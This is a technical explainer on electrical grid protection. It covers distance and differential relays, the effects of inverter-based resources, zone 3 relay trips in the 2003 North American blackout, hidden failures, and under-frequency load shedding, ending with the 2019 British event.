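A distance relay divides the voltage at its own end of the line by the current. During a fault, the result is roughly the impedance of the conductor between the relay and the fault, which is proportional to the distance. Suppose a 50 km line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, and a fault occurs 30 km away. The relay measures 60,000 V if the source drives 5,000 A into the fault, and 30,000 V if a weaker source drives 2,500 A. The ratio is 12 ohms in both cases, which is why ABB recommends distance relays for networks whose layout and fault currents change.

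The relay calculates six of these ratios, one for each pair of phases and one for each phase to earth. Only those that match the type of fault give the right distance, so the relay has to identify the faulty phases first.

Measurement errors prevent the relay from distinguishing a fault just before the end of the line from one just after it, so engineers divide its reach into zones with different delays. The times below, from McDermott and colleagues, are for a 60 Hz transmission line and include the time the breaker takes to open.

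| Zone | Reach | Time to clear the fault | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the line | 5 cycles (0.08 s) | Fast primary protection |
| 2 | The whole line and part of the next, for example 140% of the line's impedance | 25 cycles (0.42 s) | The last part of the line, and backup beyond it |
| 3 | Far into the next line or beyond it | 60 to 90 cycles (1 to 1.5 s) | Remote backup |

Zone 1 needs no deliberate delay because it stops short of the next line. Zone 2 extends into that line, so it has to wait for zone 1 of that line's relay. Zone 3 waits for the same relay's zone 2.

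Each end of the line has a relay. If both reach 80% of the line, a fault in the middle 60% is in zone 1 for both, and the two breakers open together. A fault near one end is in zone 1 only for the nearer relay. The far breaker opens after 25 cycles, and until then current feeds the fault from that side.

Those 20 extra cycles matter on a heavily loaded grid. McDermott and colleagues simulated a fault on an artificial model of the Texas grid, and one generator they tracked was barely stable when the fault lasted the full zone 2 time. They also note that up to 90% of faults are temporary, but a longer arc is more likely to do lasting damage.

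A signal between the two relays can remove the wait. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault in zone 1 trips its own breaker and sends a signal to the far end. The far relay then trips at once if it also detects the fault in its zone 2. In a blocking scheme, a relay sends a signal when the fault is behind it, and the far relay trips after a short delay unless the signal arrives.

If the signal is lost, a permissive scheme falls back on the zone 2 delay and the fault lasts longer than it should, so the scheme gives up some dependability. A blocking scheme gives up some security instead, because without the signal it can trip for a fault beyond the line and disconnect a healthy circuit.

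### Why a slower layer has to run alongside

A differential relay is selective because it doesn't respond to faults outside its zone. This also means it can't back up its neighbours when their protection fails. Time-graded relays, by contrast, back up the zones downstream of them.

| | Time-graded overcurrent protection | Unit protection (differential) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tenths of a second to seconds, with the longest delays near the source | Usually less than one cycle |
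| Communication | None | Wiring within a substation, or a channel between the ends of a line |
| Backup | Covers zones downstream | None outside its own zone |
| Sensitivity | Pickup has to be above the largest load | Can detect a few percent of rated current |
| Network changes | Can shrink the margins, so engineers have to review the settings | Little effect, because the relay compares currents at its own boundaries |
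| Link failure | No effect | Line protection stops, and overcurrent or distance protection takes over |

The fast stage of a blocking scheme has the same limitation. It covers the busbar but not the feeders, so it can't clear a feeder fault that the feeder's own protection has missed. ABB therefore says that a time-graded system must always run in parallel with the fast stage. The time-graded system's long delays matter less when a fast layer clears nearly every fault first.

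Duplicating the unit protection helps if one relay fails, but the two sets can share a weakness. NERC's *Local and Remote (Zone 3) Protective Relaying* says that complete redundancy requires separate current transformer windings, batteries, control wiring, relays and trip coils, and that it is hard to predict everything that could go wrong. Remote backup from another substation avoids most of these shared parts, but its long reach contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003.

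### When the source supplies little fault current

Time and current grading both assume that a fault draws far more current than a load. Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters and are called inverter-based resources (IBRs). According to *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026), a traditional synchronous generator often supplies at least five times its rated current during a fault. An inverter limits its output to protect its electronics and may supply twice its rated current or less.

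This narrows the gap between load current and fault current, within which engineers have to set an overcurrent relay's pickup. Suppose relay B has a pickup of 300 A and the sources feeding it are rated at 300 A in total. With the settings from the earlier example, B's delay would be as follows.

| Fault current | Source that might supply it | B's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 A (5 × rated) | Synchronous generators | 0.79 s |
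| 600 A (2 × rated) | Inverters | 1.86 s |
| 360 A (1.2 × rated) | Inverters with a tighter limit | 7.1 s |
| 300 A (1 × rated) | Inverters held at their rating | No trip |

Inverters impair current grading even more, because an inverter at its limit supplies about the same current wherever the fault is. If inverters supply most of the current, an instantaneous stage can't distinguish a near fault from a distant one.

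Lowering the pickup doesn't fully solve the problem, because the relay would start to trip on normal load. An inverter can also supply about five times its rated current for the first few milliseconds, before its controls respond. Slane and Mate warn that many such spikes together might trip some relays too early. All these effects are small when a network has only a few inverters, because synchronous generators still supply most of the fault current.

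Distance relays don't fully avoid the problem, even though the ratio of voltage to current they rely on shouldn't depend on the strength of the source. Current flowing into the fault from the far end of the line, which the relay can't measure, also affects that ratio. *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025) explains that the usual correction for this assumes synchronous generators, and cites ample evidence that distance relays can misoperate on grids with many inverters.

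Quintero, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of converter current limiting and prioritization on protection of highly IBR-penetrated networks*, simulated a fault between two phases and earth at 80% of the length of a line, on a standard test grid where inverters supplied more than half the power. With synchronous generators, the relay's estimate of the distance to the fault was close to the true value. With inverters, the estimates based on one phase and earth ranged from 81% to 125% of the line's length, depending on how the inverters controlled their current, so a fault at the edge of zone 1 could appear to be on the next line. Estimates based on the two faulty phases were much closer, but for a few milliseconds they placed a fault at the far end of the line inside zone 1, which might cause an unwanted trip.

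The same simulations tested differential protection, which generally identified internal faults correctly. But during some external faults, a few of the first measurements fell in the relay's trip region, in one case on a phase that had no fault. Quintero and colleagues conclude that the relay needs additional checks before it trips. Differential protection performed better than distance protection, but the extra checks could reduce its speed advantage.

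Inverter software affects directional relays too. Many of them use negative-sequence current, the component that appears when the three phases are unbalanced. Li, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays*, found through analysis, simulation and hardware tests that these relays can fail if the inverter simply caps its current, but work reliably if it imitates a suitable impedance. Relay engineers don't usually control that choice. Slane and Mate point out that each manufacturer uses its own control software, so a grid with ten inverters may have ten different responses to the same fault.

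Researchers are also developing relays that depend less on the size of the fault current. *Reachability-based Time-domain Distance Protection* (2026) tests one method on a simulated grid. The method took about three-eighths of a cycle to detect a moderate fault, which pushed some inverters to their current limits, and just over a full cycle to detect a more severe fault, which pushed all of them to their limits. An inverse-time relay on a conventional grid trips faster for severe faults.

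Zhao, Bouffard and Joós (2026), in *Pre-Fault Voltage Discrimination and Time-Domain Protection for Distribution Networks with Inverter-Based Resources*, detect faults from the voltage wave that spreads along a line when a fault begins. Their algorithm looks for a sudden change in voltage and compares the size of the wave with the voltage just before it. The relay trips if the wave is at least as large. Otherwise, it waits 3 ms and then checks for a third of a cycle whether the current behaves like a short circuit or like the surge into a newly connected transformer. The whole process takes less than one cycle, and it worked in simulations and in tests with a hardware controller. These checks detect a fault but don't identify which section of the network it is in, so the relays would still need a way to determine which of them should trip.

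## Why can backup protection spread a blackout?

Remote backup protection must respond to distant faults, which can be hard to tell from heavy loads. On transmission lines, this backup usually comes from zone 3 of a distance relay, which trips if the apparent impedance (the ratio of voltage to current) stays low for a second or longer. A short circuit reduces this ratio by raising the current and lowering the voltage. An overloaded line on a weakened grid can do the same without any fault.

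### When a load resembles a fault

A distance relay also measures the angle by which the alternating current lags behind the voltage. Ordinary load current lags only slightly. Fault current lags by about 75 degrees on a typical 138 kV line, according to NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011). Engineers therefore often give each zone the shape of a circle on a chart of impedance, so that it reaches furthest at the angle of a fault and less far at the angle of a load:

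reach = maximum reach × cos(75° − lag)

Suppose a zone 3 relay on a 345 kV line has a maximum reach of 100 ohms. The normal voltage between each conductor and earth is 199 kV.

| Situation | Voltage | Current | Lag | Apparent impedance | Reach at that lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 199 kV | 1,000 A | 10° | 199 ohms | 42 ohms | No trip |
| Full rated load | 199 kV | 2,200 A | 15° | 90 ohms | 50 ohms | No trip |
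| Overload with low voltage | 180 kV | 3,000 A | 35° | 60 ohms | 77 ohms | Trip after the delay |
| Distant fault | 160 kV | 2,000 A | 75° | 80 ohms | 100 ohms | Trip after the delay |

The overload draws more current than the distant fault and has a lower apparent impedance. Even so, it wouldn't have tripped the relay if the current's lag behind the voltage had stayed at 15 degrees, because the relay would have reached only 50 ohms. The lag grows when a line carries more reactive power, which sustains the voltage but does no useful work. A grid short of transmission lines needs more reactive power.

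The time delay doesn't help much when there is no fault for a nearer device to clear, because the current keeps flowing until the backup trips.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Zone 3 relays tripped this way during the largest blackout in North American history. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004). Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and tripped, correctly, because each had a real short circuit. Their power moved to other lines, including the 138 kV network below them, where overheated lines also sagged and short-circuited. FirstEnergy, the local utility, had lost its alarm system, and its operators didn't accept that the 345 kV lines were out until 15:42. Even then, they didn't disconnect any customers to reduce the load on the remaining lines.

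At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis–Star 345 kV line, although the line had no fault and there was no major power swing at the time. The line was loaded to about 120% of its rating, and the voltage at the Star end was 90.8% of normal. With FirstEnergy's rating of 1,310 MVA, that means about 2,600 A at 181 kV phase-to-ground and an apparent impedance of about 69 ohms, compared with 91 ohms at full rating and normal voltage. The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. The task force concluded that the relay had operated as designed.

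Zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays set to act like zone 3, then tripped another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. The table shows seven of the fourteen lines.

| Time | Line | What tripped it | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star, Ohio | Zone 3 | – |
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum, Ohio | A ground fault, then zone 3 after the line reclosed | 182 s |
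| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central, Ohio | Zone 3 | 7 s |
| 16:10:36.2 | Argenta–Battle Creek, Michigan | Zone 2 set like zone 3 | 90 s |
| 16:10:36.3 | Argenta–Tompkins, Michigan | Zone 2 set like zone 3 | 0.1 s |
| 16:10:36.8 | Battle Creek–Oneida, Michigan | Zone 3, or zone 2 set like it | 0.5 s |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West, Ohio to Pennsylvania | Zone 3 | 1.8 s |

For three minutes after the Sammis–Star line tripped, the grid was steady enough for power flows to settle after each loss. Then the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped, cutting the main route into northern Ohio from the south and west. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW, and power began to swing back and forth across the region.

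The Michigan relays overreached their lines by more than 200%, and they had no deliberate delay to let a neighbouring station clear a fault first. The task force's simulations indicate that the connections into eastern Michigan from the west and north weren't overloaded before they tripped. Once those connections and the line to Pennsylvania were lost, power could reach Detroit and Cleveland only by going the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and 3,700 MW surged along that route. Zone 1 relays, which have no delay, then tripped the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York. By 16:13, the grid had lost more than 508 generating units, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

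### How much the relays contributed

The task force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays the common mode of failure that accelerated the cascade's spread, but not the cause of the blackout. It estimated that without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One 138 kV line had already lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. The grid might then have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to disconnect customers in Ohio.

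That estimate depends on what the operators would have done with the extra time. The task force found that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. Slower relays would have given FirstEnergy's operators another chance to do this, but they hadn't tried to do it by hand earlier, and the company had no automatic scheme for it.

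Other relay trips limited the damage. The lines into New York opened and separated the unstable north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed in service. Most generators that disconnected automatically were fit to help restart the system. The task force also simulated schemes to split the grid deliberately before a surge and concluded that they wouldn't have worked, partly because no event that day could have triggered them in time.

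### Defects that stay hidden

The relays in Ohio and Michigan operated as set, but their settings were unsuitable for an overloaded grid. Engineers had been studying a broader version of this problem for years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* defines a hidden failure as a defect that goes unnoticed until another event on the system causes it to start a cascade. The defect can be a failed component, an inappropriate setting or a wrong connection. The relay's region of vulnerability is the area in which an event will activate the defect.

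For example, in the blocking scheme described earlier, a signal from feeder relay C stops busbar relay B from tripping fast. If the signal wire breaks, B still trips correctly for a busbar fault. But when a fault occurs on C's feeder, B receives no signal and disconnects the whole busbar. The defect may go unnoticed for years because it appears only when the grid is already dealing with a fault. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, lists 33 ways protection can fail like this.

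Wrong relay settings contributed to blackouts long before 2003. *A Systematic Approach to Meet NERC PRC-027-1 Requirements* (Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, 2022) reports that in November 1965 a wrongly set relay opened a heavily loaded 230 kV line, and the resulting overloads cut off power to nearly 30 million people in Canada and the United States. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, a 1996 article from Virginia Tech and Cornell, reports that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC recorded from 1984 to 1988. The quoted phrase is vague, so the figure doesn't show that relays caused three-quarters of those disturbances.

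*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites estimates that 10% of protection operations are misoperations, and that relay misoperations cause 70% of the events in which a grid loses two components together. WECC counted a misoperation rate of 4.3% in western North America in late 2025, less than half the 10% estimate, although the two figures may not count the same things. Even the lower rate matters during a cascade, because every trip exposes more relays to conditions they rarely experience.

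Thorp and Wang (2001), in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems*, modelled this process. In their model, a line relay is most likely to trip wrongly when its apparent impedance is within three times its zone 3 reach, and the probability falls off exponentially beyond that. A heavier load therefore increases the risk. They illustrate a cascade on a network with five busbars:

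1. Line 3 trips correctly for a fault. This exposes the relays on lines 2 and 4 and on a generator.
2. The generator trips wrongly, which exposes the relays on lines 1 and 2.
3. Line 1 trips wrongly, which exposes line 4.
4. Line 4 trips wrongly, and the whole system blacks out.

The probability of a particular chain is the product of the probabilities that some exposed relays trip wrongly and that the others don't. If each exposed relay has a 5% chance of tripping wrongly, a chain in which three relays trip and three exposures pass without a trip has a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95³, or about 1 in 9,300. If better relays halved the chance to 2.5%, the probability would fall to about 1 in 69,000, making this chain about seven times less likely.

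Thorp and Wang applied the method to a model of the New York grid with 3,000 busbars and simulated 41,053 blackouts. They ranked each relay by the load customers could expect to lose in blackouts involving it. They then chose the ten replacements that together improved the grid most, because replacing the most vulnerable relays was not the best use of a limited budget.

They assumed their probabilities rather than measuring them. They also calculated only the steady flow after each trip, which leaves out the power swings that spread the 2003 blackout. Many other simulations include even less about relays, and *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) notes that most studies of cascading blackouts take lines out of service without modelling protection in any detail.

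### Should relays have to agree?

Utilities often install two relays on a line and let either one open the breaker, which roughly doubles the number of unwanted trips, as the earlier calculation showed. Those trips have a larger effect when one disturbance exposes many relays at once.

Suppose each relay has a 1% chance of missing a fault on its own line and a 1% chance of tripping wrongly when exposed to a nearby disturbance, and that the relays' errors are independent. A fault on one line exposes the relays on 20 healthy lines nearby.

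| Arrangement on each line | Faulty line fails to trip | A given healthy line trips wrongly | At least one of 20 healthy lines trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Either of two relays | 0.01% | 2% | 33% |
| Both of two relays | 2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Any two of three relays | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Allowing either relay to trip is reasonable when the grid has spare lines. An unwanted trip on a meshed network usually interrupts nobody, while a missed trip leaves the fault in place until backup protection disconnects a larger area. But once the grid has lost several lines, one more unwanted trip may overload another line. Thorp and Wang argue that relay design favours dependability at the expense of the whole grid's security, and that hidden failures are the natural result.

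Requiring agreement helps only against errors that the relays don't share. If one in ten unwanted trips came from a flaw common to all three relays, such as the same wrong setting, a two-out-of-three scheme would trip a healthy line about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%. The chance of losing at least one of the 20 lines would rise from 0.6% to about 2.5%. At Sammis–Star, three relays with the same zone 3 setting would all have measured the same low impedance and tripped the line.

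The 1996 article proposes a more selective remedy. Engineers would identify the relays that could do the most harm by tripping wrongly, and add digital equipment to supervise only those.

### The rules that followed

In February 2004, NERC told the owners of transmission lines at 230 kV and above to review their zone 3 settings. The task force wanted the review to also cover important 115 kV and 138 kV lines, and zone 2 relays set to act like zone 3. By then, the company responsible for the Argenta lines in Michigan had cut the reach of its relays from 88 to 55 ohms. At the same voltage and lag, it would take 60% more current to trip a relay at the new setting.

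NERC couldn't enforce its rules in 2003 because it was a voluntary organisation. As Patel and colleagues recount, the US Congress responded to the blackout with a 2005 law that led to mandatory standards. One of them, PRC-023, sets requirements for relay loadability, the load a line can carry without its relays tripping. A related standard, PRC-026, deals with relays that trip during power swings from which the grid would recover.

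PRC-023 limits how far a backup relay can reach, but engineers can recover some of the lost reach by changing the shape of the relay's zone. In one of NERC's examples, the loading rule limits the reach to 34 ohms at a lag of 30 degrees. If the circular zone reached furthest at 75 degrees, the angle of the line, its maximum reach would be 34 / cos 45° ≈ 48 ohms. NERC's example sets the angle of maximum reach at 90 degrees instead, which gives a reach of 34 / cos 60° = 68 ohms at that angle and about 66 ohms at 75 degrees. The relay can then detect faults about a third further away with the same allowance for load.

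PRC-027, the coordination standard with the six-year reviews described earlier, came into force in April 2021 and covers the order in which relays trip during real faults. Patel and colleagues describe how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which owns about 300 miles of 230 kV lines, prepared for it. One engineer had generally been responsible for all the protection settings, and the calculations were kept in paper binders. When experienced staff retired, the district lost much of the reasoning behind the settings. A wrong setting can last a long time in those conditions, because a relay that operates according to the wrong setting will still pass a test against it.

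### Remote backup or better local backup?

Some engineers would rather replace long-reach backup than restrict it. They would put a second, independent protection system in the same substation, along with breaker-failure protection, which opens the surrounding breakers if one fails to open. According to the task force, many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above.

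NERC gives several reasons for preferring local backup. It is usually faster, disconnects less equipment, and doesn't need the long reach that leads to trips on load. Remote backup is also hard to set when other lines feed current into the fault. Suppose a relay protects a line with an impedance of 10 ohms and has to back up the next line, of 40 ohms. With no other current feeding in and a 25% margin, it needs a reach of 1.25 × (10 + 40) = 62.5 ohms. If a third line feeds an equal current into the junction, twice the relay's own current flows through the second line, so the voltage drop there doubles and the relay measures that line as 80 ohms. It then needs a reach of 1.25 × (10 + 80) = 112.5 ohms, the figure NERC calculates for a layout of this kind. If the third line is out of service, the same setting extends well past the end of the second line. NERC adds that such a setting may break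 the loading rule unless engineers cut the load region out of the zone.

The case for remote backup comes from events where local protection failed completely. At the West Wing substation in Arizona in June 2004, a 230 kV line short-circuited to earth. The signals to trip the line's breakers and to start the breaker-failure protection both went through one auxiliary relay, which failed. Remote protection took 20 to 40 seconds to clear the fault. The grid lost ten 500 kV lines, six 230 kV lines and more than 4,500 MW of generation, and several transformers failed catastrophically a couple of weeks later.

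Local backup can't help when a single part or a single person disables all of it. In Florida in February 2008, someone troubleshooting a 138 kV switch had turned off both its primary and breaker-failure protection when the switch short-circuited. Remote relays had to clear the fault, and the disturbance disconnected 22 transmission lines and about 3,650 MW of customer load.

Remote backup can expose other hidden defects even when it works. At the Broad River power station in August 2007, another auxiliary relay with no duplicate failed, and remote backup cleared the fault in about half a second. In that time, a failed relay tripped an additional line, and badly coordinated settings disconnected two more generating units.

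*Third zone revisited* (Horowitz and Phadke, 2006) takes a position between the two camps, describing where zone 3 is useful and where engineers can remove it. Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, from two US utilities and a relay manufacturer, still treat long-reach zones as a way to cover the loss of a relay, breaker or battery in a neighbouring substation, provided the zones stay secure under load. NERC prefers local backup for single failures and accepts remote backup as a safety net for multiple failures. For the safety net, it suggests that owners may want to favour security over dependability, the reverse of the usual bias.

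The events in Arizona and Florida suggest also putting backup protection on the transformers that join two transmission voltages. A relay there can detect a fault on the lower-voltage side that the line's own protection has missed, and disconnect the transformer before the fault spreads to the higher-voltage lines. The relay is close to the fault, so it needs less reach than one at a distant substation. In Arizona, the utility's investigation concluded that this protection would have cleared the fault much faster and prevented the damage. NERC now recommends backup protection for these large transformers, partly because replacing one usually takes at least six to twelve months.

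## How does staged load shedding stop a falling frequency?

Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers because the grid is using more power than its generators produce, even though the equipment supplying those customers has no fault. The protection described so far disconnects equipment only when it is faulty or appears to be. Load shedding is a last resort, and planners try to disconnect enough load to stop the frequency falling without disconnecting much more.

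### Why frequency falls

Most large generators turn in step with the grid, so the frequency is a measure of their speed. When a power station drops out, customers go on drawing the same power. The missing part comes at first from the energy stored in the remaining generators' rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls with them. Its rate of fall, in hertz per second, is

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

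where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the load. H is the inertia in seconds, meaning the time for which the stored energy could supply the whole load. The 2 is there because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so the rotors give up about 2% of their energy for each 1% of speed they lose.

With H = 4 s, a 20% shortfall uses 5% of the stored energy every second. The rotors lose 2.5% of their speed each second, so the frequency of a 60 Hz grid falls at 1.5 Hz/s. With H = 1 s, the same shortfall makes it fall at 6 Hz/s. Solar farms and batteries have no rotor turning in step with the grid, so H generally drops when they replace conventional power stations.

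Governors, the speed controllers on turbines, slow a fall in frequency by admitting more steam, gas or water as the turbines slow down. Many motors also help because they draw less power when they turn more slowly. Grid operators also pay some generators and batteries to hold power in reserve. Load shedding is for shortfalls too large or too sudden for all of these to handle.

Relays all over a connected grid measure nearly the same frequency, apart from small differences in the first moments, so the frequency doesn't show where generation was lost. Relays can work without that information because disconnecting 100 MW of load relieves the shortfall by about the same amount wherever the load is. Planners therefore grade load shedding by severity alone. They assign groups of customers to blocks, and each block has its own set point, the frequency at which its relays start to act.

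### Four blocks at two speeds

Suppose a 60 Hz grid suddenly has a 20% generation shortfall. Four blocks, each with 7% of the load, have set points of 59.5, 59.2, 58.9 and 58.6 Hz. Each block disconnects 0.2 s after the frequency reaches its set point, and this time includes both the relay's delay and the opening of the breaker. The table leaves out governors, reserves and the drop in power use as motors slow.

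| Block | Set point | Reached, H = 4 s | Disconnected, H = 4 s | Reached, H = 1 s | Disconnected, H = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.33 s | 0.53 s | 0.08 s | 0.28 s |
| 2 | 59.2 Hz | 0.53 s | 0.73 s | 0.13 s | 0.33 s |
| 3 | 58.9 Hz | 0.97 s | 1.17 s | 0.18 s | 0.38 s |
| 4 | 58.6 Hz | Never | – | 0.23 s | 0.43 s |
| Total load shed | | | 21% | | 28% |

With H = 4 s, shedding block 1 cuts the shortfall to 13% and slows the fall from 1.5 to just under 1 Hz/s. Shedding block 2 cuts the shortfall to 6% and slows the fall to 0.45 Hz/s. After block 3 is shed, the generators produce slightly more than the remaining customers use. The frequency stops falling at about 58.8 Hz and starts to climb, so block 4 stays connected.

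With H = 1 s, the frequency passes all four set points before the first block disconnects. It is still dropping when blocks 2 and 3 disconnect, and reaches a low of about 58.0 Hz. By then block 3 has made up the shortfall, but block 4's relays have been timing for 0.15 s and the frequency is still far below their set point, so instead of resetting, they disconnect another 7% of customers for no benefit.

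This over-shedding leaves a surplus of 8% of the original load, which drives the frequency up at 2.4 Hz/s. If the governors did nothing, the frequency would pass 61.8 Hz about two seconds after the shortfall began. Generators have protection against running too fast as well as too slowly, and if some of them trip, the grid is short of power again.

An earlier block can affect whether the next one trips only if it disconnects before the frequency reaches the next set point. That requires

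spacing between set points > rate of fall × total delay

In the example, the blocks are spaced 0.3 Hz apart and the delay is 0.2 s, so the scheme can shed one block at a time only if the frequency falls no faster than 1.5 Hz/s. The case with H = 4 s is at this limit, since block 1 disconnects just as the frequency reaches 59.2 Hz.

Breaking the rule does no harm if the shortfall is large enough to need every block whose timer is already running. Over-shedding happens when the shortfall is moderate but low inertia makes the frequency fall fast.

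### Rules for the blocks

SERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding Requirements*, the regional standard for the south-eastern United States, limits how planners can choose the blocks:

- The scheme must be able to shed at least 30% of peak demand, using at least three set points.
- The highest set point must be between 59.3 and 59.6 Hz, and the lowest no lower than 58.2 Hz. Blocks amounting to at least 30% of peak demand must have set points of 58.4 Hz or higher.
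- Set points must be 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart.
- Each relay must wait at least six cycles, or 0.1 s.

Until April 2022, no set point could be below 58.4 Hz. In the earlier version of the standard, SERC said the six-cycle delay was meant to stop relays from tripping on brief swings in frequency. The delay makes unnecessary trips less likely but slows the response, as it does for a fuse or an overcurrent relay.

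The four blocks in the example add up to 28%, so they would fail SERC's first requirement. No scheme that SERC allows could follow the fall of 6 Hz/s either. Even with the widest spacing, the shortest delay and a breaker that opened instantly, the fastest fall a scheme could follow would be 0.5 Hz / 0.1 s = 5 Hz/s. With a more realistic total delay of 0.2 s, the limit is 2.5 Hz/s at the widest spacing and 1 Hz/s at the narrowest.

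Wider spacing leaves room for fewer blocks, because the set points have to fit between the frequency at which the reserves should have acted and the frequency at which generators start to disconnect. Six blocks of 5% fit between 59.4 and 58.4 Hz if they are 0.2 Hz apart. At 0.5 Hz apart, only three fit, and each must shed 10% of the load to reach the same 30% total, so the scheme can match the shortfall only in coarser steps.

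SERC requires planners to simulate shortfalls of 13%, 22% and 25%. The two smaller figures came from simulations run to find the worst overshoot in the region's schemes. In a scheme with 10% blocks, a shortfall slightly larger than one or two blocks can leave a large surplus. A 13% shortfall may need a second block, which leaves a surplus of 7%, while a 25% shortfall needs three blocks and leaves 5%.

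Blocks seldom contain exactly the planned share of load, because a utility disconnects whole feeders, which typically carry about 10 MW each. SERC lets each block exceed its planned share by up to three percentage points or fall short by one, so a block planned at 12% may contain 11% to 15%. A utility with less than 100 MW of load needs only one block.

British load shedding starts at a lower frequency. ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), from the company that balanced the British grid at the time, gives 48.8 Hz as the first set point on a 50 Hz system. That is 2.4% below normal, equivalent to about 58.6 Hz on an American grid, where a scheme under SERC's rules might already have shed most of its blocks. The British blocks grow from 5% to 7.5% and 10% of demand as the frequency falls. The lower starting point gives reserves a wider frequency range to act in before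 any customer loses supply, but leaves a narrower range for shedding blocks before generators disconnect.

### Staying clear of the generators' own protection

Running a steam turbine below its normal speed can damage its blades, so generators have under-frequency protection of their own. If they trip before the blocks have done their work, the shortfall grows. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the standard for the whole North American grid, therefore sets a floor for the frequency in simulations of shortfalls up to 25%. The floor is 58.0 Hz for the first two seconds. It then rises with time, according to

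floor = 0.575 × log₁₀(t) + 57.83

where t is the time in seconds. After 10 s the frequency must be above 58.4 Hz, and after a minute it must have recovered to 59.3 Hz.

Another curve, which is 0.2 Hz below the floor at first and for most of the minute, applies to generators. Planners must include in their simulations the settings of any large generator that would trip above this curve. They must repeat the simulations at least every five years and run them for each part of the grid that might split off on its own. A 25% shortfall is far more likely in an isolated part than on a whole continental grid, because that part may have depended on power from elsewhere.

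The standard also caps the frequency to limit overshoot, at 61.8 Hz initially and 60.7 Hz after 30 s. Disconnecting load tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high in the Iberian blackout of 2025. Transformer cores saturate if the voltage is high while the frequency is low, so NERC allows the ratio of voltage to frequency to exceed 1.18 times normal for no more than two seconds in total. Transmission owners may have to switch equipment automatically to hold the voltage down.

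The frequency can also stop falling but stay too low if the blocks have removed almost all of the shortfall. For this case, SERC allows extra relays with higher set points and a delay of at least a second.

### A scheme that failed its test

WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025) reports that the frequency in western North America fell below the 58 Hz floor in simulations of a 25% shortfall from each of the last three assessments, in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

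The northern part of the western grid uses two plans, which require utilities to fit either 28% or 31.1% of their load with relays that disconnect it when frequency falls. In the 2023 simulation, only 25.6% of load had these relays, and about 24% was in blocks set to disconnect at 58.3 Hz or higher. Even if all of those blocks worked, they couldn't cover a 25% shortfall without governors or reserves.

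WECC offers two explanations. Utilities check their armed load at peak demand, which in the north generally comes in winter, while the simulation used a summer day. The model may also have been wrong, because renaming a load can remove its link to its relay in the model. Some blocks also took longer to disconnect than the plans allow.

That limit is 14 cycles, or 0.233 s, including the breaker's operating time. With set points 0.2 Hz apart, each block can disconnect before the next starts timing only if the frequency falls no faster than about 0.86 Hz/s. One plan puts its top two set points 0.1 Hz apart, which halves that rate to 0.43 Hz/s for those two blocks. At H = 4 s, a 25% shortfall would make the frequency fall at 1.9 Hz/s, and three blocks of the 31.1% plan would be timing before the first disconnected. All three would be needed, since together they hold 17.7% of the load. At H =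 1.6 s, a 10% shortfall would make the frequency fall just as fast, and the same three blocks would shed nearly twice as much load as necessary.

WECC planned to correct the model first, then have utilities arm more load, and raise the required percentages only if that failed. It also wanted to revise the western version of NERC's standard, which didn't set out what planners must do after a failed simulation. Crane (2026) reported in *Notice of WECC-0157 Ballot Results* that a ballot in April 2026 approved changes to the western version.

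### Britain, 9 August 2019

The British scheme operated for the first time in over a decade on a Friday afternoon in 2019. Lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in under 0.1 s and reconnected the line about 20 s later, as designed. In the same second as the strike, the grid lost far more generation than a lightning strike should cause. The times and figures below come from ESO.

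| Time | Event | Generation lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small generators trip on the voltage disturbance | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| 16:52:33 | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| 16:52:34 | Steam turbine trips at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators trip because the frequency is falling fast | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
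| 16:52:58 | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 Hz | – | 1,481 MW |
| 16:53:31 | Gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and the first block disconnects | – | 1,691 MW |
| 16:53:58 | Staff trip the other gas turbine | 187 MW | 1,878 MW |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency is back at 50 Hz | – | 1,878 MW |

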